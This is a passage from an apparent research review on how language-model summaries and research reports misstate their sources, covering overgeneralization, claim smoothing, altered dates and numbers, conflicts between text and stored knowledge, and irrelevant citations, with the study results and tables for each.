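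The percentages include some mild cases. For the four older models, the number of summaries that moved from past to present tense equals the total number of overgeneralizations under every prompt for which Peters and Chin-Yee give a breakdown. Every counted case thus seems to have involved a change of tense, and sometimes little else changed. In one published example, surgery that "was associated" with fewer cancers became surgery that "is associated" with fewer cancers, which many careful readers would accept. This change counts the same as the more serious error in the dulaglutide summary.

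Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's rate of overgeneralization rose from 29% to 67%, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 14% to 8%. Lowering the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that chatbots may overgeneralize because developers train them on human ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers. As support, they point out that ChatGPT-4.5, then a preview version, overgeneralized less than most of the other new models. But the Claude models were finished products, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals in how much they generalized. If training on ratings is the cause, its effect must depend heavily on how the developer does it.

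In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 scientific conclusions to 432 people, and to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 50 chats each. On a five-point scale of how broadly generic conclusions apply, biomedical researchers averaged 0.48 points lower than laypeople, ChatGPT-5 0.25 points higher than laypeople, and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher. The people and models also chose which of four wordings would best report a statistically significant finding with a medium effect. Of the people, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the latter 52% of the time, often because it would be easier for non-experts to use. DeepSeek mostly agreed with the people.

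This experiment shows that a model can prefer broad wording without being confused about a source. It also suggests that the wording matters, since laypeople read it more broadly than scientists do. But the experiment did not involve writing summaries, and the two models disagreed about wording, so it can't show that current models overgeneralize when they write.

*Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* describes a similar case, in which GPT-5 overstated the certainty of the evidence. The question was whether an operation to fix the shoulder blade in place helps people with muscular dystrophy to use their arms. GPT-5 acknowledged that there were no randomized trials and that all the data were observational, but still answered "yes" instead of "no evidence".

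Scientific writing also provides some indirect evidence. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" became 22.8% less frequent in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use. Writing assistants may have removed them, but the comparison can't distinguish this from a change in researchers' own habits.

### Conclusions that smooth over mixed evidence

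A research report draws on many sources, so the page a conclusion cites may support it while other sources in the same report limit or contradict it. Comparing the conclusion with the cited page alone can't detect this problem. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls it smoothing. A claim is smoothed if it is a conclusion from combined evidence, some of that evidence supports at least part of it, and the whole claim is stronger or broader than the body of evidence warrants.

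The SmoothScore program first uses a model to copy out a report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, with any nearby hedges and conditions. Two agents then search every document the report cites, including those not cited for the conclusion being checked. The support agent collects findings that make the conclusion more plausible. The skeptic agent collects findings that contradict or limit it, and separately labels those that only confirm a limitation the report already states. The program then groups the findings by subject, such as speed.

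Finally, GPT-5 scores each conclusion from 1 to 5, according to the smallest repair that would make it faithful to the evidence.

| Score | Repair needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Change the scope, certainty, comparison or cause, but keep the main direction |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially, or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as material smoothing, and 4 or more as severe. The judge doesn't simply count findings for and against. One report predicted that a training method for reasoning models would become "a mainstream component" of their training. The agents found 61 pieces of evidence for this prediction and 77 against, but it scored only 2. Much of the opposing evidence showed that the method works poorly on some tasks or has good alternatives, and a method can be mainstream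 despite both.

The researchers tested seven systems on 125 questions from four datasets: ResearcherBench, ScholarQA-CS2, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics. Answering each question required synthesizing several documents. The systems produced 5,674 conclusions. The ranges below show each system's lowest and highest result across the four datasets.

| System | Mean score | Material smoothing | Severe smoothing |
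|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 1.66–1.95 | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 1.82–1.93 | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 2.20–2.42 | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 2.30–2.55 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu (open model) | 2.49–2.70 | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| QUEST (open model) | 2.50–2.88 | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.05–3.27 | 85–93% | 22–35% |

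Even for the best systems, about a quarter of the main conclusions needed a material correction. The developers ranked differently on the 2025 summaries, where Claude models stayed closest to the originals and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o was among the worst. The tasks and models differ, so a developer whose models summarize single texts well may not do as well on research reports.

The number of documents that a system cites can't explain most of the difference in scores between systems. Citing many documents could put a system at a disadvantage, because the skeptic agent has more text in which to find objections. Gemini, which scored worst, cited two to five times as many documents as Luna or Sol. But among reports by the same system, the number of cited documents had almost no relation to the score. QUEST also smoothed far more than Luna, though it cited about as few documents.

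The human check raises a larger doubt about the exact percentages. Two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. GPT-5 matched the first researcher almost as well, at 56% and 93%. However, that researcher agreed that smoothing was material in only 62% of the conclusions to which GPT-5 gave 3 or more. The researcher also saw less difference between systems:

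| System | Researcher's mean score | GPT-5's mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | 1.96 | 1.71 |
| DR Tulu | 2.16 | 2.60 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 2.71 | 3.04 |

The researcher and GPT-5 rank the systems in the same order, but the gap between Luna and Gemini is 0.75 points in the researcher's scores and 1.33 in GPT-5's. Two other models tested as judges also produced this order, although both gave higher scores throughout. The ranking of these three systems is therefore fairly secure, but the share of materially smoothed conclusions depends on the judge. The check did not cover the two Claude systems, so their position behind Luna and Sol rests only on scores from GPT-5, which comes from the same company as Luna and Sol.

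Three patterns recurred across systems, and each corresponds to a form of improper linking:

- In unsupported composition, the model combines separate findings into a conclusion that nobody has tested. One report named three techniques for making AI models cheaper to run and stated that using them together "ensures" fast responses in very large models. Each technique saves computation in some settings, but none of the documents tested all three at once. The score was 3.
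- In scope expansion, a result from particular conditions loses those conditions. A report described a family of image-recognition models as needing "substantially fewer parameters" and being "less prone to overfitting", which means memorising training examples instead of learning general rules. The documents showed that these models are often as large as their rivals or larger, and can overfit more when data are scarce. The score was 4.
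- In premature closure, the wording declares an open problem solved. A report on training a shared model across institutions claimed that a method "fundamentally resolves" the differences between their data while "strictly preserving" privacy. The documents showed that performance still falls as the data differ more, and that attacks on privacy remain possible. The score was 5.

The wording of the question also seems to matter. Smoothing was more pronounced when a user asked which of two approaches was more promising, since the question presupposes a winner and qualifications weaken the case for one. When asked such a question, Luna favoured one way of training models on images and text, although several documents it cited showed the rival approach doing as well or better. Requests for an overview of a topic had a similar effect, as systems combined several results into one statement or generalized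 from a single finding.

### What the agents read, and what they were told

A model can't report a limitation that it has never seen, and the agents rarely opened the pages they cited. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened 95 of 496 cited pages, or 19%, and in 45 of its 65 reports it opened none. For the rest, it relied on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 cited pages, or 2%, but it may have read more, because Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form and the researchers could count only separate requests for a full page.

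Opening pages does not by itself prevent smoothing. QUEST visited 74% of the pages it cited on the same dataset and still smoothed more than Luna. However, the model that writes QUEST's report receives only an extract of each visited page. A second model reads the page and selects the extract based on what QUEST was looking for, so it can easily omit contrary findings.

To test the effect of reading, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 write new reports on 61 of the ResearcherBench questions. In some versions, each model received the full text of the documents its own first report had cited, with web search turned off. In others, it received "calibration instructions" to give the conditions under which a result holds, report disagreements between sources, avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion than the sources establish, and avoid conclusive language unless the sources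 warrant it. The table gives the share of materially smoothed conclusions.

| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Combining full documents with instructions removed more than half of the material smoothing in both models, and neither change came close to that alone. Instructions had little effect on Luna when it worked from snippets, probably because the qualifications it was supposed to report were not in its input. Full documents alone left half of Sonnet's conclusions materially smoothed, so having the qualifications available was not enough. GPT-5's answer about muscular dystrophy is consistent with the Sonnet result.

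The instructions succeeded where Peters and Chin-Yee's request for accuracy had backfired, probably because the instructions named specific faults to avoid, while the earlier prompt only forbade inaccuracies in general. The newer models may also follow instructions better. However, the instructions closely match the judge's criteria, so some of the gain may come from more cautious wording that readers would hardly notice.

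Greater caution could also make reports less useful. Singha Roy and colleagues did not measure this for the new reports, but a separate experiment is somewhat reassuring. Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their original reports using the evidence that the support and skeptic agents had found, and GPT-5 graded the results against checklists that experts had written for each question. Scores rose by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 when they revised without new material. The revised reports were two to three times as long as the originals, so they take longer to read.

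### Which inferences are legitimate?

The main objection to treating every unstated conclusion as an error is that useful synthesis requires inference. People often ask a research system a question because no single page answers it. A report that only repeated each source's conclusions would leave readers to weigh them on their own. Peters and Chin-Yee accept a version of this argument for science. They call generalization from evidence an essential part of how science acquires knowledge, and note that the public wants to know what results mean now, and for people beyond those studied. The instructions for SmoothScore's judge also allow "reasonable inferences across findings".

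Arithmetic is the least controversial inference, and even Wikipedia's ban on original research allows it, but the quantities must be comparable. Luna concluded that LIMO, a method for training models to reason, "appears stronger in broad benchmark performance" than a similar method called s1. LIMO's paper reports higher scores, but the two studies ran their tests differently, so the difference between the scores is an unreliable comparison even when the subtraction is correct. Luna included this caveat when it had the full documents.

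A conclusion that the sources strictly entail is equally safe, because it cannot be false if they are true. Suppose that, according to one page, the city closed all its bridges to lorries in 1988 and that, according to another, the Ostrey Bridge belongs to the city. Then the Ostrey Bridge must have closed to lorries that year. This would not follow if the first page had "most" instead of "all". The Lahaina sentence fails for a similar reason, since a general description of Hawaiian life doesn't guarantee that every town fitted it.

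An article can legitimately draw other conclusions if it marks them as interpretation. It cites the sources for the facts and presents the conclusion as its own, no more firmly than the facts allow. In the bridge example, it could report the closure and the fall in road deaths, and add that the closure may have contributed to the fall but that neither source examines this. Wikipedia's rule on synthesis would exclude even this sentence, but a reader of a research report can see which part comes from the sources.

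Adding a hedge doesn't narrow a claim that is too broad. Peters and Chin-Yee found that overly broad summaries often contained "suggests" or "may". According to one, a study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing blood clots after hip and knee replacements. The study had reported a difference in clots within 90 days among patients having the operation for osteoarthritis. The word "suggests" makes the claim less certain but doesn't limit it to those patients or that period, and it attributes the summary's broader conclusion to the study.

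The boundary between faithful and unfaithful statements is least clear when an inference depends on background knowledge. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) gives the example of a golfer wearing a green jacket. Golf fans know that this means winning the Masters Tournament, but a reader with only the source would not. Because annotators disagree about how much common sense to allow, the study adds two categories between faithful and unfaithful, one for statements that depend on outside knowledge and one for statements open to more than one reading. These categories identify disputed statements but don't determine which ones an article may include.

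People also disagree about how much contrary evidence it takes to refute a conclusion. The judge's instructions in SmoothScore offer the sensible principle that stronger claims take less evidence to refute. A single sound counterexample refutes "this method always works", but a few failures do not refute "this method can work". Users often ask for claims that fall between the two, such as "this method is the most promising". Applying the principle to these claims still takes judgment, as shown by the fact that the two researchers gave identical scores in only 58% of cases.

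A ban on inference would make research reports much less useful, as the objection says, but most of the errors described here are not necessary for useful synthesis. With full documents and instructions, Luna still recommended the same combination of safeguards for training a shared medical model across institutions, but added that the documents did not support the claim that these safeguards remove the technical or legal barriers. Its score improved from 3 to 1. Sometimes, though, the advice has to change. One report on models that keep learning new tasks advised against permanently freezing the parts that store earlier skills. The version written from full documents with instructions listed freezing as one of several workable methods. This advice is less decisive, but the earlier version had ruled out an option that the report's sources supported.

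## How do paraphrases change dates, numbers and other facts?

When a model cites the right source but paraphrases it inaccurately, the name or number in its sentence often appears on the cited page, but in connection with a different event, person or place. A reader who finds it there may take the whole sentence as confirmed.

### The Crimean Bridge sentence

Shao and colleagues use as their example a sentence from STORM's article on the 2022 explosion on the Crimean Bridge. The sentence begins "Completed in June 2020", then describes the bridge as a major supply route for Russian forces and as significant to Russia's claim over the territory. It cites sources 2 and 11. Source 2 is Wikipedia's article on the bridge, which dates the first scheduled passenger train to 25 December 2019 and the opening for freight trains to 30 June 2020.

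June 2020 does appear on the right page, but as the date when freight traffic began, six months after passenger trains started crossing. The quoted lines don't establish that the freight opening was the last stage of the project, which might have justified "completed". "Opened to freight trains in June 2020" would have been accurate and only three words longer.

The published evidence for this example is incomplete, because Shao and colleagues quote only source 2, and the quoted lines don't cover the supply route or the territorial claim. Source 11 may support those, and it might also give June 2020 as the completion date. If so, the two sources together would support the sentence. The researcher who classified the error presumably checked both sources.

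### Kinds of change

Research on automatic summaries had already sorted such changes into classes. Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, adapt a typology that Pagnoni and colleagues published in 2021. By their account, it covered about 99% of the errors in 2,250 summaries written by models. They use six classes:

- A predicate error changes what happened, or whether it happened.
- An entity error changes the person, organisation or thing involved.
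- A circumstance error changes the time, place or quantity.
- A co-reference error makes a pronoun or a merged sentence refer to the wrong person or thing.
- A discourse link error reverses the order of two events, or cause and effect.
- An extrinsic error adds a detail that the source doesn't contain.

Extrinsic errors add details that are not in the source, so they don't count as inaccurate paraphrasing. Reversing cause and effect could also count as improper inferential linking. The table gives a pair of examples for each main kind of change. Most are shortened from Bai and colleagues' examples, but the event pair comes from STORM, and the unit and speaker pairs use the invented Ostrey Bridge.

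| What changes | Source | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Her last stage role was in *My Fair Lady*. | Her last stage role was in *Bless This House*. |
| Date | Munich built its column to the Virgin Mary in 1638. | Munich built the column in 1714. |
| Number | The shooting killed 10 students and 2 teachers. | The shooting killed 2 students and 10 teachers. |
| Unit | The main span is 210 metres long. | The main span is 210 feet long. |
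| Event | The bridge opened for freight trains in June 2020. | Builders completed the bridge in June 2020. |
| Order of events | A Hollywood labour dispute ended, and Disney then announced delays. | Disney announced delays, and the dispute then ended. |
| Place | He wrote his last work in France and Italy. | He wrote his last work in France. |
| Speaker | A haulage company called the closure unnecessary. | The city's engineer called the closure unnecessary. |
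| Lost hedge | Box-office revenue for 2023 should reach $9 billion. | Box-office revenue for 2023 reached $9 billion. |
| Lost condition | Net revenue attributable to the parent company | Net revenue |

Other classifications divide numerical errors more finely. *FRED* (2025), a study of errors in financial text, separates wrong amounts from time errors, such as the wrong fiscal year. In one example, the year changes but the amount, $576.2 million, stays the same. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) sorts newspaper corrections, with separate classes for dates, values, digits and units. One correction changes the year Apple unveiled the first iPhone from 2004 to 2007. Human writers make many of the same kinds of error, so a wrong date alone doesn't show that a model wrote the sentence.

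### Testing whether models recognise the changes

Bai and colleagues deliberately created a large set of such errors. They started with BBC news stories and Wikipedia articles of 300 to 1,000 words. A model summarised each one, and a second model found the lines that supported each sentence of the summary. Three models voted on whether that support was sufficient, and a model rewrote any sentence that failed. A model then inserted an error of a chosen type and explained the change.

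This produced 15,660 training examples and 519 test examples from other documents. Of the test examples, 252 contain no error. After GPT-4.1 discarded doubtful test examples, three people checked 140 of the remaining ones and found two mistakes, both in summaries that were meant to be error-free. Bai and colleagues chose which errors to insert, so the number of examples in each class doesn't show how often models make those errors.

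They trained two small open models on the first set and compared them with larger general models. The table shows how often GPT-4o and the better of the two trained models chose the right class. The last two columns come from an older collection of news summaries, which contains real errors made by summarisation models.

| Class | GPT-4o, inserted errors | Trained model, inserted errors | GPT-4o, real errors | Trained model, real errors |
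|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | 85% | 93% | 59% | 42% |
| Entity | 62% | 90% | 50% | 48% |
| Circumstance | 45% | 86% | 25% | 49% |
| Co-reference | 75% | 100% | 6% | 24% |
| Discourse link | 0% | 90% | 0% | 17% |
| Extrinsic | 95% | 97% | 14% | 11% |
| No error | 92% | 88% | 69% | 80% |

Training helped a great deal with inserted errors but much less with real ones. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because a real summary can contain several errors and the models tend to name only one. But the trained model probably also learned to recognise the particular ways Bai and colleagues altered the text. When a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, inserted the errors, the trained model's average fell from 92% to 82%, compared with 45% for the best general model.

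Discourse link errors reverse the relation between two events but leave the events themselves unchanged, so checking names and dates does not reveal them. GPT-4o classified none of the 30 discourse link errors correctly and labeled 18 of them error-free.

Models are better at noticing that a detail has changed than at identifying which one. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) gave nine models official customs documents from Bangladesh and statements in which a value, a date or the name of a regulation was wrong. On average, the models flagged 91% of the wrong statements but identified the altered detail in only 49%.

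### Compression and merging

An article is much shorter than its sources, so the model has to fit several clauses into one. This may have caused the Crimean Bridge error. The source gives different dates for two openings, and STORM's sentence has room for only one short phrase before its main point. Shao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Shortening a source is often harmless. Bai and colleagues reviewed false alarms from their trained models and found that many involved acceptable shortening. A summary may mention one exhibit as an example of what a museum holds, but it distorts the source if it implies that the museum holds nothing else. Dropping a single word, such as "including", can create that implication.

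The customs documents provide firmer evidence that models can give a correct date but attach the wrong event to it. Sobhani and colleagues gave the models a starting date and an interval, such as "three years later", and asked which rule was then in force. An answer with a correct date but the wrong rule earned at most half a point. When the models had the right documents in their input, this partial credit still added 8 to 16 percentage points to their scores. At least 16% to 31% of the answers, depending on the model, therefore contained a correct date but were otherwise wrong or incomplete. The documents mix Bangla with English and use two calendars, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary web pages.

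Merging two passages can attach a detail to the wrong subject. In one error that Bai and colleagues inserted, the source reports that a newspaper broke a story and that a district attorney did not return requests for comment, but the merged sentence states that the newspaper did not return them. Models also make this mistake on their own, and it accounts for most of the unsupported numbers in the earlier audit of papers by AI agents.

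Models also make errors when passages in the prompt disagree. Sobhani and colleagues added a confident false statement about a rule to the prompt, next to the documents that gave the correct one. No model answered more than 28% of these questions correctly. Because the false statement was in the prompt, this result is about conflicting texts rather than stored knowledge, although their abstract describes the models as following a parametric answer. A model writing an article from retrieved sources can face the same conflict when a search returns both an old and a new version of a page.

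Models can change numbers even when they translate a text without shortening it. *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (2026) describes translations in which "14 Uhr", German for 2 pm, became 2:30 pm, and others that kept the month and year of a date but dropped the day. The study used small open models, so larger ones may make such mistakes less often. Still, citing a source in another language adds a translation step in which a fact can change.

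### When stored knowledge conflicts with the text

A model may also replace what it reads with what it learned in training. For example, a page may give a city's new population, but the model writes an older figure that it saw many times in training and cites the page. The result looks like a misreading. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between a passage and the model's knowledge from conflicts between passages and from inconsistencies within the model's knowledge.

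Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. In one condition, a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director, came just before the question. In another, the model first answered from memory and then received the false sentence as a new source that contradicted its answer. The table shows how often each model followed the text and gave the false answer.

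| Model | Well-known fact, false sentence only | Well-known fact, after own answer | Little-known fact, after own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 71% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 95% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94% | 43% | 64% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72% | 54% | 85% |

Four of the five models almost always followed the text when it came alone. Most followed the text less often once they had committed to an answer, especially on well-known facts. DeepSeek's figures are low partly because it hedged, giving neither answer about a quarter of the time in that condition.

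The instructions mattered even more. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, and all five followed it every time. When told to use their own knowledge instead, they followed the document in 6% to 71% of cases. Systems that write articles from retrieved sources usually tell the model to use only those sources, so its stored knowledge is unlikely to replace a date that a single passage states plainly.

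The danger is greater when the evidence is mixed. *ViAdminShift* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, reports that models accept a coherent passage that contradicts what they know, but often give the answer they remember when some passages support it and others conflict with it. A research system that collects dozens of pages will often retrieve this mixture, particularly on subjects that have changed recently. A system that drafts an answer before looking for sources also resembles the condition in which the models had already committed to an answer.

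These experiments are limited evidence about paraphrasing because the false sentences were short and direct, and the models only had to name an answer, not write an article. Jeripity Venkata also cites research showing that results from artificial conflicts don't reliably carry over to real retrieved text. In any case, stored knowledge is unlikely to explain the Crimean Bridge sentence, because the date in that sentence is on the cited page.

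### Facts that change before the model reads them

News articles often give dates that readers can work out only if they know the publication date. Yasuda and Ishihara (2026), in *Reproducing Omitted Temporal Expressions in Japanese News for Retrieval-Augmented Applications*, counted 303 such expressions in 97 articles from the Nikkei newspaper, about three per article. The most common type left out the month or year, as in "the 2nd". Others were relative, such as "yesterday" or "last month". Systems often store passages separately from the publication date, so it may be impossible to work out the date from a retrieved passage alone.

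If the model copies "last month" from a source into its article, the words match the source but refer to a different month. Five of the Wikipedia editors' comments on STORM were about how it handled time. One editor objected to the word "now" in an article on a cyclone. Another noticed that "as of December 13" had no year in an article on a 2022 earthquake. Shao and colleagues do not trace these phrases to the sources, so the phrases may have come from GPT-4 itself.

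Missing information seems to be a larger problem than the arithmetic. When Yasuda and Ishihara gave GPT-4o the publication date and marked the relative expressions to resolve, it resolved 99% correctly in the Nikkei articles and 98% in a set of online news. Three of the 256 expressions that they tried to resolve in the Nikkei articles depended on another date in the text. These are harder because the model must first find the right event to count from. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an earlier finding that most models, and people, got worse at ordering the events of a biography when relative expressions replaced the dates.

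The customs questions show a similar difference. When Sobhani and colleagues supplied the right documents and stated the date in the question, the best model answered 75% correctly. When the question gave a starting date and an interval instead, the best score was 68%, and eight of the nine models scored 11 to 21 points lower than with a stated date. The two sets of questions also differed in other ways, so the interval may not explain the whole difference.

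A fact can also change when software extracts the text from a scanned page or a PDF. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a test of extraction software, includes errors in which the day and month are swapped, milligrams become grams, or a percent sign or the word "not" is lost. A model that repeats the extracted text faithfully will then contradict the page it cites. Good software rarely makes such mistakes. Sobhani and colleagues had volunteers check the text that Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted from their customs documents, and fewer than one word in a thousand was wrong. But a single wrong digit can change a date, and readers can't detect the error from the citation alone.

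### Quotations in a test on 102 articles

Quotations show whether a model can reproduce a source exactly, before any rewording. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested this on 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. They gave the PDFs to OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM. Each tool filled in a database with one row per article, including a supporting quotation and its page number. A program then searched for each quotation in the article's PDF, ignoring differences in spacing and hyphenation.

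| Tool | Quotations given | Word for word | On the stated page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Code | 101 | 101 | 98 |
| NotebookLM | 101 | 94 | 42 |

The other seven quotations came from the right articles, but NotebookLM had dropped or changed words without marking the changes. It also mixed two systems of page numbers, and the table counts a page number as correct if it matches either system.

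The tools then wrote longer reviews of the same articles. Codex used no direct quotations. A reviewer checked the quotations in only two of the ten themes in Claude Code's review, and all of them were accurate. NotebookLM used two direct quotations, and both were faulty. It attributed one to an article by Fery and Faranda, but the sentence came from a referee's comment on their manuscript and doesn't appear in the article. The other had the wrong page number, and in the words around it NotebookLM had changed "mechanism" to "mechanics", which made the sentence nonsensical.

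Codex and Claude Code quoted the articles perfectly but often misjudged how much the articles discussed the Spanish plume. Of the 102 articles, 84 mention it only in passing. Claude Code classified 40% of these 84 as discussing it substantially, NotebookLM 77% and Codex 79%.

The two expert reviewers also found errors in the reviews' own wording. One review said that a warm conveyor belt, a stream of warm air, brings cooler air. Another abbreviated "capping inversion" as CIN, which stands for "convective inhibition". A program that searches for quotations would miss both errors. In a third error, one review called the plume a warm, moist layer, as several of the source articles do, although the original definition describes warm, dry air above a moist layer. Al Kalbani and colleagues count this as an error in the review, but a citation to one of those articles would support the sentence.

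## Why do models cite pages that are unrelated to the sentence?

Readers can usually tell that a cited page is irrelevant by opening it, but it is harder to tell how the page got into the article, because several faults in a system lead to the same kind of citation.

### The superconductor and the video game

In July 2023, researchers in South Korea announced that a material called LK-99 conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature, but other laboratories soon failed to confirm it. A sentence in STORM's article on LK-99 misprints the name as "LK-9" and states that "comparisons have been drawn" between the material's performance and the dynamic resolution of video games such as *Battlefield 2042*. Dynamic resolution makes a game's picture less sharp when the computer can't keep up. The sentence cites a guide to the best settings for running that game at a high frame rate. Shao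 and colleagues classify this as citing an irrelevant source and don't discuss it further, but the error required two separate faults to occur together.

One fault was in the search. Shao and colleagues don't give the query that returned the guide, but the word "performance" may be the link, since it appears in both the guide's title and STORM's sentence. Two later steps also failed to exclude the page. STORM's filter for untrustworthy pages doesn't test whether a page is on the subject, so a reliable guide to a video game can pass. In the published outline of the program, every page that passes the filter joins the article's collection of sources, even if the simulated expert's answer didn't use it. The later ranking against a section's headings only orders the sources, so when a section has few good ones, a poor match can still come near the top.

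The other fault was in the writing, where GPT-4 connected the guide to LK-99 through a comparison instead of ignoring it. GPT-4 didn't name anyone who had drawn this comparison, and a guide to game settings can't show that anyone had. The sentence is therefore also an example of improper inferential linking, and a second reader might have classified it that way.

STORM's instructions may have encouraged the invention. According to the prompt for the simulated expert, the model has "gathered the related information" and should make its response "as informative as possible". The model must also support every sentence, but the prompt has no instructions for handling off-topic pages. Shao and colleagues suggest adding a step to filter the content of retrieved pages, although their reason is to make articles more neutral and balanced.

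### Other routes to the same error

The comparison in the LK-99 sentence was invented, so a different citation would not have fixed it. In other cases, the sentence is true and a good source exists. The table uses the Ostrey Bridge as an example to show four ways a model can end up citing an irrelevant page, and how to fix each one.

| Route | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses an unrelated search result | A search for "bridge rules" returns a guide to the card game, and the article compares the lorry ban with a rule of the game. | Delete the sentence |
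| The model attaches the wrong marker | The article takes the length of the main span from passage A but cites passage E, which is about road deaths. | Change the marker |
| The model writes from parametric knowledge and adds a citation | The article states that the bridge's designer, Ada Lindqvist, also designed a concert hall. No passage mentions the hall, and the article cites a page on the bridge's repainting. | Find a source for the hall, or delete the claim |
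| The page shares only a name or topic | The article states that Lindqvist studied in Vienna and cites a page about a botanist with the same name. | Find a page about the engineer, or delete the claim |

These routes can combine, as when a shared name causes a search engine to return the botanist's page and also causes the model to accept it. The botanist's page is the most misleading of these sources because it contains the words "Ada Lindqvist studied in Vienna". A source that shares only a topic with the sentence is a milder problem. Two real examples are the page on Luxembourg's press council in Bayer's test article and AutoSurvey's citation for the GDPR.

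Small models attach the wrong citation marker often enough to matter. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested open models on questions with answers in Wikipedia. When an answer contained a number, usually a year, from the retrieved passages, four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters cited a passage containing that number in 85.7% to 99.5% of cases. For the worst model, the citations in about one case in seven led only to passages without the number, although the model had taken it from another passage in its input. Many of those passages were probably on the right subject, so an auditor wouldn't call all of these citations irrelevant.

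### What happens inside a model when it cites

When a model cites a source, some part of its internal calculations must make the citation marker more likely than the alternatives. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) looks for that part in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters.

In the experiment, the model answers short questions, each with a single one-sentence document. For example, given the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and a question about Uganda's capital, the model completes the sentence "The capital of Uganda is". Under the instructions, the model should cite the document if it is relevant, and otherwise answer from its own knowledge without a citation. Each question runs twice, once with the document that contains the answer (the relevant run) and once with a randomly chosen sentence of the same form and length about something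 else, such as the capital of another country (the distractor run). The rest of the prompt is identical, so any difference in citing must come from the document.

After the answer, the model can open a citation with a square bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. At each step, a model gives every candidate for the next piece of text a score, called a logit, and a higher score makes that piece more likely. Van Dort and Heuss subtracted the full stop's logit from the bracket's. The difference, L, is high when the model is about to cite and low when it is about to stop.

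They then used activation patching. As a model processes a prompt, each of its components produces intermediate numbers, called activations. Patching copies the activations of one component from one run into the other and leaves the rest of the calculation to continue. If copying a component's activations from the relevant run makes the model start citing in the distractor run, that component carries information that matters for citing. The score measures how much of the difference between the two runs the patch restores:

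> score = (L after patching − L in the distractor run) ÷ (L in the relevant run − L in the distractor run)

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the tendency to cite. For example, if L is 4 in the relevant run and −4 in the distractor run, a patch that raises L in the distractor run to −2 has restored 2 of the 8 points, for a score of 0.25. Van Dort and Heuss also patched in the opposite direction, copying activations from the distractor run into the relevant one, to find the components the model needs in order to cite.

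No single component controls citation. Van Dort and Heuss describe a chain of many:

1. In the first layer of the model, a component changes the representation of the name "Uganda" where it appears in the document.
2. The model passes this information to the place where "Uganda" appears again, in the question. The question is the same in both runs, but patching the activation at that one word was enough to restore or break the citing. The activation there seems to record whether the name has already appeared in the document.
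3. Components in the middle layers add to the signal. Disrupting a single one of them could remove more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but restoring one usually brought back only 10% to 30%. Several conditions apparently have to hold together before the model cites.
4. Later layers combine the signals and raise the bracket's logit above that of the full stop.

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that models rely heavily on a shallow cue when they cite, namely whether the same name appears in both the document and the question. They add that the model may choose to cite through a process parallel to the one that produces the answer. If so, a citation is poor evidence that the answer came from the document.

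This would explain why a model cites the botanist's page for a fact about the engineer, but the experiment doesn't quite show it. The document in the relevant runs both repeats the name and contains the answer, while the one in the distractor runs does neither, so matching names reliably identifies a relevant document in this test. A stronger test would use a document that names Uganda without giving its capital, such as a sentence about its coffee exports. The suggestion that there are two separate processes is also tentative, because van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer and so could not compare the two.

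### Turning citations up and down

Making the output of these components stronger or weaker changed how often the model cited, as we would expect if they control citing. When van Dort and Heuss multiplied the output of the components that favour citing by 1.2, the model added more than 90% of the missing citations, with almost no effect on its answers. Multiplying the output of the components that citing depends on by 0.6 removed nine of 13 citations to documents that the model should not have cited, and slightly reduced the accuracy of its answers.

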